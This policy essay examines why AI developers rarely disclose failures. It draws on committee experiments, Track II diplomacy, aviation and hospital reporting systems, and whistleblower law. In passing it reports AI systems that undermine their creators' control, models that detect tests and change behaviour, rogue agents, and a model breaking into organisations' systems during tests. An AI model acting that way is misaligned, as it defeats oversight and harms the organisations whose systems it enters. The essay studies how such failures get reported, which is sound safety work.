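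That gap combines very different results for the two colours. A committee could choose red only if both members voted for it, and observed members were reluctant to change their minds because doing so would expose them as non-experts. Observed committees were wrong 51% of the time when the jar was red, against 26% for private committees, but only 16% of the time when it was blue, against 28%. Publicity can therefore help when the worst mistake is to abandon the status quo too easily.

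Fehrler and Hughes also tried keeping the conversation private while showing the observer each member's vote. Non-experts were still willing to admit ignorance. But experts lied to their partner about the colour of their ball 19% of the time, apparently to look better by comparison, and these committees made almost as many mistakes as the fully observed ones. AI developers may face a similar temptation, because even if their remarks in a closed meeting are private, customers still compare their products. A company that has solved a safety problem may therefore gain by letting its rivals struggle with it.

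### From committee members to companies

The speakers in these studies were individuals with their own reputations to protect, and none was confessing to an accident. A student in Zurich risked a few francs by admitting ignorance, and a Fed member who asked a naive question might have looked foolish. A company that admits to a serious failure may face a lawsuit or an official inquiry even if the speaker is never named. The evidence therefore applies better to doubts and opinions, such as an engineer's view that current tests are inadequate, than to reports of particular incidents.

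The audience also differs. Privacy worked in the laboratory because the person who set the members' pay couldn't hear them. At a meeting like the Athens session, regulators and competitors are in the room, and in relation to them a developer's representative is in much the same position as a student under observation.

The Fed offers an example of this from before 1993, when members still thought their discussions were private. Hansen and colleagues cite a remark by Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, that young, ambitious presidents of regional banks with families to support tended to be more moderate in opposing the Fed's governors. Keeping the public out didn't help because the governors were in the room.

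Finally, companies may not believe a promise of secrecy. Committee members at the Fed believed for years that no record of their words survived, and then saw the transcripts published. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a company to assume that any recorded meeting may become public.

### What AI meetings have put on record

The public summaries of three meetings give some idea of what participants disclose in this setting. The oldest is from the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments, companies and researchers held eight roundtables on 1 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names the chairs but attributes no remark to any other participant. Its most concrete warning was that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The summary cites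 no test result or incident to support this. One roundtable concluded that developers' safety policies needed to improve within months, a criticism of the companies that did not reveal what had gone wrong.

The Athens session in 2025 was about incidents, but in its report The Future Society mentions only cases that were already public, such as teenage suicides after conversations with chatbots and espionage by state-backed hackers using AI. It groups the discussion under ten themes, including late detection, poor documentation and untested emergency plans. It warns that dangerous behaviour often appears first in models that companies use internally, but gives no example. Participants gave familiar reasons for companies' silence, such as legal liability and damage to reputation. They worried that purely mandatory schemes produce reports written only for compliance, and that voluntary schemes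 miss serious harm.

On 12 May 2026 about 40 experts, some of them from AI developers, met at the European office of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, they discussed how much access outsiders need to test models. They drew up a matrix that sets levels of access against risks such as stolen credentials and leaked trade secrets. Participants thought that testers could no longer rely mainly on the standard interface that customers' software uses to access a model. They were also concerned that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, though the summary doesn't identify a model that had done so.

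None of the three summaries describes a specific, previously unknown failure. Anthropic's public account of its July 2026 incidents, by contrast, gave dates, the number of test runs and a description of what the model had done. At least on the public record, one named developer has disclosed more than the participants in all three meetings combined.

This is weak evidence about what people said in the room. If a developer had described an unreported incident, anyone writing a summary under the Chatham House Rule would have had to remove the details that identified the company, and perhaps the whole story. The organisers also had aims other than getting developers to admit failures. Bletchley was a diplomatic event, the Athens session was meant to produce policy recommendations, and RUSI's meeting was about access for testers. To find out whether such meetings make developers more candid,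 a researcher would have to interview participants in confidence and ask whether any developer had fixed something because of what it heard there.

### Guessable speakers and unverifiable claims

So few companies train the most capable models that a detail such as the month or the type of model may identify an unnamed speaker's employer. A larger meeting hides the speaker better but also puts more rivals and officials in the audience.

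Frank conversation may then move to smaller groups. Greenspan feared that publishing transcripts would push the Fed's honest exchanges into informal meetings beforehand, and a former governor recalled that Greenspan already visited governors individually in the week before the committee met. At AI conferences, engineers who trust each other probably compare failures in the corridors. This may be very useful to them, but regulators and other companies will not learn what they said.

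Anonymity also makes remarks harder to interpret. The Athens report states that many organisations have plans for responding to incidents but often haven't tested them. This deserves a lot of weight if a developer's employee was admitting it about her own company, but less if it was a campaigner's accusation, which may have been a guess. Because of the Rule, the report's readers can't tell who said it.

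Some of what companies say in closed meetings will be no franker than their press releases. A company can choose whom to send, and its lawyers can approve that person's remarks in advance. The Rule hides the speaker's identity from the public, but it can't protect an employee from a manager who is also at the meeting. If Malesky and colleagues are right, the Vietnamese delegates were in a comparable position, since their own leaders punished them rather than the voters.

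Even a speaker with no script may be wrong or dishonest. At the end of every round, students in the Zurich experiment learned the true colour of the jar and whether their partner was really an expert. Participants in a closed AI meeting rarely find out whether what they heard was true. If a developer's representative says that the company has had no serious incidents, the listeners can't tell whether the company is safe, hasn't looked for incidents, or is hiding something. They also can't publicly attribute the claim to the company, so an outsider who knows better can't contradict it. An organiser could reduce this problem by asking each developer to bring evidence that the others can examine, such as a redacted record of a model's actions.

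## Unofficial diplomacy between rival countries

In a closed meeting between people from rival countries, a speaker has to worry about helping a foreign government as well as embarrassing an employer. Diplomats call such a meeting Track II if everyone attends as a private person, and Track 1.5 if officials join in an unofficial capacity.

### How the talks work

A think tank, a university or a private mediator usually hosts unofficial talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a fairly typical dialogue. In October 2025 the Committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund held four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing, the eighth round in a series. Former officials met experts from universities, think tanks and industry, and the two delegations then published an agreed text and a list of their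 members. Outsiders can therefore learn who attended and what they agreed on, but not what each person said.

Participants in unofficial talks speak only for themselves, so a government can hear the other side's proposals without having to accept or reject them, and can disown its own citizens' ideas if they cause trouble. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend the Chatham House Rule for talks on AI and suggest that organisers consider keeping some attendees' names from the public. But they don't think organisers could or should hide those names from governments. The secrecy mainly protects participants from the press and from political opponents at home.

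Most series of unofficial talks bring back many of the same people. This builds trust, and anyone who misleads the others has to face them again. Guest and colleagues expect ideas to reach governments and companies mostly through participants' private conversations with their own organisations. A joint statement can also show each side that experts on the other share its worries. But a participant may have little influence at home, and the others can't easily tell whether that is the case.

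### Pugwash and the missile-defence treaty

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Admirers often credit the conferences with helping to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences.

In the early 1960s many people, including Soviet generals, thought missile defences could only make a country safer. Some American scientists disagreed, because a defence gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country will want 200. Both sides will have spent a lot of money, and if the defence fails in a war, twice as many warheads will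 land.

Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The paper did not persuade the Soviet side, and later that year a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, published an article in favour of missile defence. American and Soviet scientists kept discussing the subject, partly in a smaller group whose American leader was the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. But a year later the Soviet government agreed to negotiate, and the 1972 treaty limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

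Two political scientists have argued that the scientists' meetings mattered. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, describes how American experts developed the theory of arms control at home, persuaded their own government, and spread their ideas to Soviet colleagues through contacts such as Pugwash. Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, focuses on the Soviet side and argues that centralised power made it hard for Soviet scientists to reach their leaders, but that a leader they convinced could change policy quickly.

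In this case, the Americans shared an argument that Soviet scientists could check with their own physics and arithmetic, and they did not have to admit that anything of theirs had gone wrong. Disclosing an accident would have required such an admission. In September 1957, less than three months after the first Pugwash conference, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Western public learned of it in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, and the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. A Soviet scientist may have told an American colleague in private, but if so, that was not how the public found out.

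Even the influence of the argument is hard to prove. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, states that Pugwash was influential in achieving the treaty, but offers no evidence. The treaty has other plausible explanations. The Soviet defences around Moscow worked poorly, new American missiles with several warheads could overwhelm them, and Congress's decision in 1969 to fund an American system gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on secret Soviet weapons and did not attend Pugwash, urged his leaders in 1967 to accept limits on missile defence. Guest and colleagues cite research showing that President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communists.

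Confidentiality makes the influence of such talks harder to trace. An idea may leave no record if a participant hears it from an unnamed speaker and repeats it to a minister over dinner. Evangelista could draw on interviews and Soviet archives after the Cold War ended. Researchers studying today's AI talks lack both archives and hindsight, so they depend heavily on what participants tell them.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

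In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Governments knew about the talks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024) identifies the host as the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation.

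The developers who took part were apparently all from North America. DailyAI relays that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not participate. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. An OpenAI engineer who described a failure therefore could not have expected a large Chinese competitor to describe one in return.

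Published accounts of the two meetings, which stayed secret for months, mention shared concerns such as misinformation but don't report anyone revealing a failure or dangerous capability. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because all the accounts derive from one newspaper's sources, who had reasons to leave out anything sensitive. Still, the secrecy would have made the meetings a good place for an admission, and none has become public since.

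### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have left a much fuller public record. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the series in 2023 with computer scientists Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Each meeting ends with a signed statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements.

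| Meeting | Commercial developers whose staff signed | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | Global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance | Red lines that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Anthropic, Zhipu AI | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Anthropic, StepFun | AI systems that deceive people or escape control |

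Nobody from OpenAI or Google signed any of the four statements, though people can attend without signing. An American developer and a Chinese one were both represented at least in Venice and Shanghai, but reports of the Geneva meetings don't suggest that this was true there.

The Shanghai statement comes closest to discussing failures. It warns that some existing AI systems have shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and gives case studies. But IDAIS presents the cases as part of a growing body of evidence, so they were probably published findings rather than admissions made at the meeting.

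In Venice, the scientists proposed that developers demonstrate the safety of their systems to domestic authorities and that independent auditors get access to the companies' staff and records. They also wanted experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting. Even supporters of international dialogue therefore expected developers to give detailed evidence to their own governments first.

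The fifth meeting took place in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the statement, which predicted that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, which Tsinghua University also published, describes AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. It doesn't identify any model with this dangerous capability, any developer, or the tests behind the claim.

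The London statement describes loss of control over AI systems as a future risk, although the rogue agents that Cable and colleagues later traced had been active since at least early March. Anthropic, for one, found its own incidents only in July, so the statement's wording doesn't mean anyone in London was hiding something.

### Other talks up to 2026

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. One of the longest-running, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, covers AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) explains that mutual interest rather than mutual trust has sustained the dialogue, and that it lets participants test ideas before their governments have settled positions. Participants can do this without admitting to any failures, and it resembles the part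 of Pugwash that Adler and Evangelista admired.

Developers were better represented in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Huawei. Its list of priorities may be a clue to what worries the companies, since people rarely ask for research on problems they have already solved, but it reveals no particular failure.

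Officials can hear ideas more directly in Track 1.5 talks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society, met in Beijing in August 2026. The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust, and MLex doesn't mention any AI developers attending.

### Why developers may say less to a rival

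One advantage of confiding in a foreign expert is that a professor in Beijing, for example, can't fine an American company. But telling a rival country's experts about a failure gives them intelligence. If a company tells them that its model broke out of a test and entered a real organisation's network, they learn that the model is good at hacking, and an explanation of how it happened may reveal something about how the company trains its models.

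To prevent leaks, Guest and colleagues advise organisers of Track II meetings to set guidelines against sharing technical specifics, choose participants who will follow them, and keep discussion on conceptual issues. This is sensible, but it rules out sharing most of what another developer would need to fix the same fault. A well-run Track II meeting may therefore be designed to produce less candour about failures than a conversation between engineers in their own country.

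Export controls add a legal risk. US rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens in conversation. Published research is generally exempt, so a cautious lawyer will tell an employee to discuss only what the company has already published. Chinese participants may worry that Washington could use an admission of weak safeguards to justify tighter limits on chip sales.

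Espionage is a further concern. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) describes an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff by email. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their output, an accusation China called groundless (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to share information with one another about such copying (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). These American developers were therefore candid with each other partly to protect themselves from the companies that a Track II organiser would want to invite.

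Participants may also doubt that what they say will remain confidential. Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than the Americans have to theirs, as was the case with Soviet scientists at Pugwash. Americans who attend can face suspicion at home for talking to an adversary.

### The official channel between Washington and Beijing

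The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the missile-defence argument, this principle required neither side to reveal a failure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel collapsed mainly because it relied on generalist diplomats and security officials rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over the most capable models.

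During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a new dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which commit the countries to "establish a bilateral communication channel." Unlike a Track II meeting, the channel would let one government warn the other officially.

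There is no public sign that anyone has used the US-China AI incident channel. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Either government could send a warning without telling the public. But the countries' record with direct lines is not encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

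Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the channel could work without strategic trust because both countries have the same vulnerabilities. Agreed contacts and procedures could help them establish what happened and what was intended early in a crisis. That is a more modest aim than learning from accidents. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need to persuade Beijing that the break-in was not an attack, but would not have to explain how the company's safeguards failed.

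Even this limited message may be hard to believe, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A warning would be more credible if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, or came with records that the other side could check. Both require the developer to find the failure quickly and tell its own government.

Lim and Kok point out that the private sector has no part in the proposed system. A developer would therefore have to decide to report a failure to its government, and the government would then have to decide to pass the report on. If developers reported half of the serious failures they knew of, and the government passed on a tenth of those, the other country would hear about one in twenty. Secrecy between the governments might lead them to pass on more reports, but it would not lead developers to report more failures unless they also trusted their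 own government not to use the reports against them.

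## How individuals report mistakes in confidence in aviation and medicine

American pilots once had similar doubts about trusting their government with reports of what had gone wrong. The United States addressed those doubts in 1976, after a crash that might have been prevented if news of an earlier near miss had spread.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountaintop. All 92 people on board died. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

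### Why NASA holds the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme in 1975 to collect such warnings. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so pilots who reported their own mistakes to it risked punishment. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's recognition that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 15 April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

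In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and licensed pilot, describes using a confidential reporting system. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and Accascina heard permission to enter busy airspace when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing happened, but Accascina reported the mistake because the report went to a body with no interest in assigning blame and filing promptly brought some immunity.

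### From a form to a public warning

Reporters write their name and phone number on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as proof of filing. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and decide whether it describes a hazard that somebody needs to know about at once. They can phone the reporter to fill in gaps, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous.

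The analysts then remove names, airlines and anything else that could identify the reporter. The public database gives the time of the event only as a month and a six-hour block of the day. After that, NASA can't tell who sent the report. The programme's staff say they have never revealed a reporter's identity. Anonymity is easier to protect in aviation, where thousands of flights take off every day, than in AI, where only a few companies train the most capable models.

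If a hazard needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer, but can't order them to act. By April 2026 it had sent more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It sent 36 in February 2026, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control. NASA also puts selected reports in the public database and retells some in a monthly newsletter, so pilots at every airline can learn from them.

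According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month early on and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports. Pilots sent 69% of them, flight attendants 15% and air traffic controllers 3%.

### What the FAA promises not to punish

The FAA makes two separate promises. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, it doesn't use a report to NASA, or information derived from one, to punish anyone. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake some other way, for instance from radar. For those cases an FAA circular, AC 00-46F, adds a waiver of punishment. The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine and no suspension if all of these conditions hold:

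- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot lacks the competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

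Accidents and crimes fall outside both promises. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name still on them.

The waiver is worth much more to a pilot who suspects that a controller was watching than to one whose mistake nobody noticed. Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts that people who think they may have been seen will come forward. AI developers are harder to watch. Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers can see a stray aircraft without a report, whereas the public didn't know about the containment failures of summer 2026 until the companies chose to disclose them.

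Applying these rules unchanged to AI would also exclude some of the most important cases. For example, Claude broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests. That was closer to an accident than to a near miss, and unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime.

### Why report counts are not accident rates

NASA doesn't know how many mistakes pilots make, or what share of them it hears about. According to NASA (2021), reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. The pandemic had grounded flights, so we can't infer anything about candour from the 39% drop. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that when the number climbed back above 100,000 in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture". That may be right, but more flights or more mistakes would also have raised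 the number.

The waiver probably distorts the mix of reports as well. Pilots gain the most from reporting mistakes that the FAA can see and punish, such as flying at the wrong altitude, so the database may overrepresent these mistakes relative to how dangerous they are. A researcher can conclude that a hazard occurred at least as often as people reported it, but not that it is more common than another hazard or getting worse.

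Trends in reported incidents can be hard to interpret, as Danish figures on runway incursions show. In a runway incursion, an aircraft enters a runway without permission. *Occurrence Reporting in Denmark* (Christensen, 2007) gives 23 reported cases among private pilots in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The Danish aviation authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and Christensen, who worked there, describes the later figures as a gradual improvement. The jump in 2003 suggests that the campaign first made people report more. If so, some of the later fall could be because the campaign's effect on reporting wore off.

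### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark also provides the clearest before-and-after test of a protected channel. Danish air traffic controllers who let two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance used to risk punishment if they reported it. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members weren't reporting. A parliamentary committee took up the issue, and parliament changed the law the next year without a dissenting vote.

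SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes Denmark's reporting system, drawing on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who was head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic service, Naviair. Controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports must report listed events or face a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and makes leaking them an offence. At Naviair, the supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open.

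*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004) includes Nørbjerg's figures from 2003 for Naviair, which received 15 reports in the year before its new reporting system and 980 in the system's first year. Over the same period, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

The increase in reported losses of separation is a better measure of candour than the larger increase from 15 to 980 reports overall. Controllers already knew that a loss of separation was serious, and they became about three times as likely to report one, assuming that the true number stayed much the same. (A count from radar recordings could have tested that assumption, but the published figures don't include one.) Most of the other 900 or so reports concerned events that controllers hadn't reported before, and the regulator's new list included equipment faults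 and deviations from procedure. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) confirms that many were of a type not previously reported. Pilots had used a voluntary system before the law, and their reports rose by more than 75% after it.

### Confidentiality, immunity or duty

The Danish law made three changes at once, so its results can't show which of them mattered. Two earlier events, one Danish and one Dutch, give some idea of which did.

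| Event | What changed for people who report | Effect on reports |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997 | The aviation authority had to release reports under freedom of information law | Half the 1996 number by 1998 |
| Netherlands, after an incident in 1998 | Prosecutors took three controllers to court | Controllers' reports fell by 50% |
| Denmark, 2001 | Confidentiality, immunity and a duty to report | Naviair: from 15 to 980; pilots: up by more than 75% |

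The forced release of 1997 is the best evidence on the effect of confidentiality alone. People who reported had no immunity before or after it, so the main change was that journalists could now read their reports. Danish accident investigators also stopped sharing information with the authority then, which may explain part of the fall in reports. If pilots' reports halved along with the total, a 75% increase after 2001 would have brought them back to only about 88% of their 1996 level. For pilots, the new law may have mostly reversed the fall that publicity had caused.

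The Dutch case is better evidence on immunity. The pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet were taking off from Amsterdam in low visibility when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and abandoned the take-off. Moxon, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that a court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' reports of incidents still fell by half, and the head of the Dutch air traffic service said that it was still suffering. The trial publicised the controllers' mistakes and also exposed the controllers to possible punishment, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of immunity.

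No comparable event shows the effect of the duty to report on its own. The duty probably worked partly by making it risky to stay silent about an event that a colleague had to report. After 2001, a Danish pilot who came too close to another aircraft had to report it, even if a controller was responsible. SKYbrary explains that the controller was then safe from punishment only if he or she had reported the same event.

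If the two halvings are any guide, restoring confidentiality and restoring immunity might each double the number of reports. Together they could therefore explain the threefold rise in reported separation losses, even if the duty to report had no effect. The rest of the increase to 980 is probably due more to the duty and its list of reportable events. This is a rough guess from two countries and two professions, and the combined effect may not be as large as multiplying the two suggests.

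The European Union later adopted the same combination. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed events within 72 hours. It bars employers from penalising them for reporting, and bars governments from prosecuting unintentional breaches that they learn of only from a report. Wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk remain punishable.

Such exclusions needn't deter many people if they are narrow and clear. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, estimated in the foreword to the Roadmap that only about 10% of the actions behind bad events are culpable. New Zealand's aviation authority chose to prosecute only recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence, and the authority believed this made many people hesitate to report.

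### Harm that hospitals miss

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave American hospitals a protected way to report errors. A hospital can send accounts of them to a government-approved Patient Safety Organization and ask what other hospitals have learned from similar errors. Privilege generally keeps the material a hospital prepares for these reports out of court, but it doesn't cover the patient's medical record. The Act also bars a hospital from punishing an employee who reports to the organization in good faith.

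Unlike ASRS, the Act protects the institution as well as the individual, which makes it closer to what AI developers want. The inspector general of the US health department had doctors look for harm caused by medical care in the records of several hundred patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Investigators then measured how much hospitals knew about this harm by asking them which of the cases their own systems had captured.

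The inspector general reported in 2012 that hospitals had captured 14% of the harm that patients suffered in October 2008. A second report, in 2025, found that they had captured about half of the harm from October 2018. These studies cannot show whether the privilege caused the improvement. The first custodians under the Act opened between the two periods, at the end of 2008, but hospitals also adopted electronic records and better ways of finding harm in that decade, and the studies have no comparison group of hospitals without the privilege.

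The reasons for the missing reports suggest that the privilege does even less to increase reporting. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators said that staff hadn't reported 62% of all the harm because they didn't see it as something to report. Another 25% was harm that staff usually reported but hadn't on that occasion. Christensen divides the decision to report into recognising that something is reportable, weighing the value of reporting it against the fear of consequences, and finding the system easy to use. Confidentiality reduces only the fear. Administrators may have understated fear, since it would reflect badly on them, but a nurse who thinks a bedsore is normal won't report it, however strong the protection is.

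More reporting hasn't clearly led to safer care either. The inspector general's reviews found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018, although the methods differed somewhat. The 2025 report found that hospitals had investigated few of the cases they recorded and had made improvements after even fewer.

In 2019 the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. The studies of missed harm deserve more weight than these hospitals' opinions.

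The privilege has also conflicted with duties to report. Florida requires hospitals to keep and submit reports of serious incidents, and its constitution gives patients a right to see records of those incidents. One hospital argued that it could withhold such reports because it had placed them in its system for reporting to the custodian. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2017. A developer required by law to report an incident could face a similar dispute if it sent the same account through a privileged channel.

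### What an AI engineer would risk

Pilots have an unusual reason to care about reporting mistakes, because it helps prevent accidents that could kill them. Most doctors are in no physical danger from their own mistakes, which may be one reason medicine has struggled more than aviation to get people to report them. An engineer who configures an AI test badly is rarely in physical danger from it either.

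The FAA issues pilots' licences, so it can promise not to suspend the licence of a pilot who reports a mistake. AI engineers don't need a licence, and they fear losing their jobs, their shares and their standing among colleagues. A government can forbid employers to retaliate, but it doesn't control these penalties and so can't waive them in advance, as the FAA does with a suspension.

Air traffic controllers had a similar problem, since the FAA is their employer as well as their regulator. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that after controllers got their own non-punitive scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, their share of reports to ASRS rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011. ASRS officials also thought the reports had become more candid. Some of the rise came from ASRS starting to process copies of reports to the new scheme. Still, the increase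 fits the idea that NASA's promise hadn't dealt with what controllers feared from their employer.

A reporting system needs more than NASA's good reputation to succeed. NASA also runs one for American railways, which Wei and Heim contrast with ASRS. Only 23 of 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use the system only if their employer takes part, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's consent. An AI scheme that depended on companies' consent could fail in the same way. Wei and Heim add that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, and that AI companies have almost no unions.

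The closest AI equivalent to a pilot's report would be an engineer admitting they had left a test environment connected to the internet. ASRS gives pilots a custodian outside the company and protection for honest mistakes, but no established scheme offers such an engineer the same. Governments have instead built channels for whistleblowers, who usually accuse others rather than report their own mistakes.

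### Channels for AI staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

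California's SB 53, which also places reporting duties on companies, addresses the letter's second complaint. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The version on FindLaw protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention journalists or other developers.

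Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with their directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

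That last rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that such disputes discourage everyone else from raising concerns, whether or not the dismissal was fair.

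SB 53 leaves many people and risks out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group it protects. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* examines the final wording and finds these limits:

- Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Whether this includes, say, a security engineer may be for a court to decide.
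- Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

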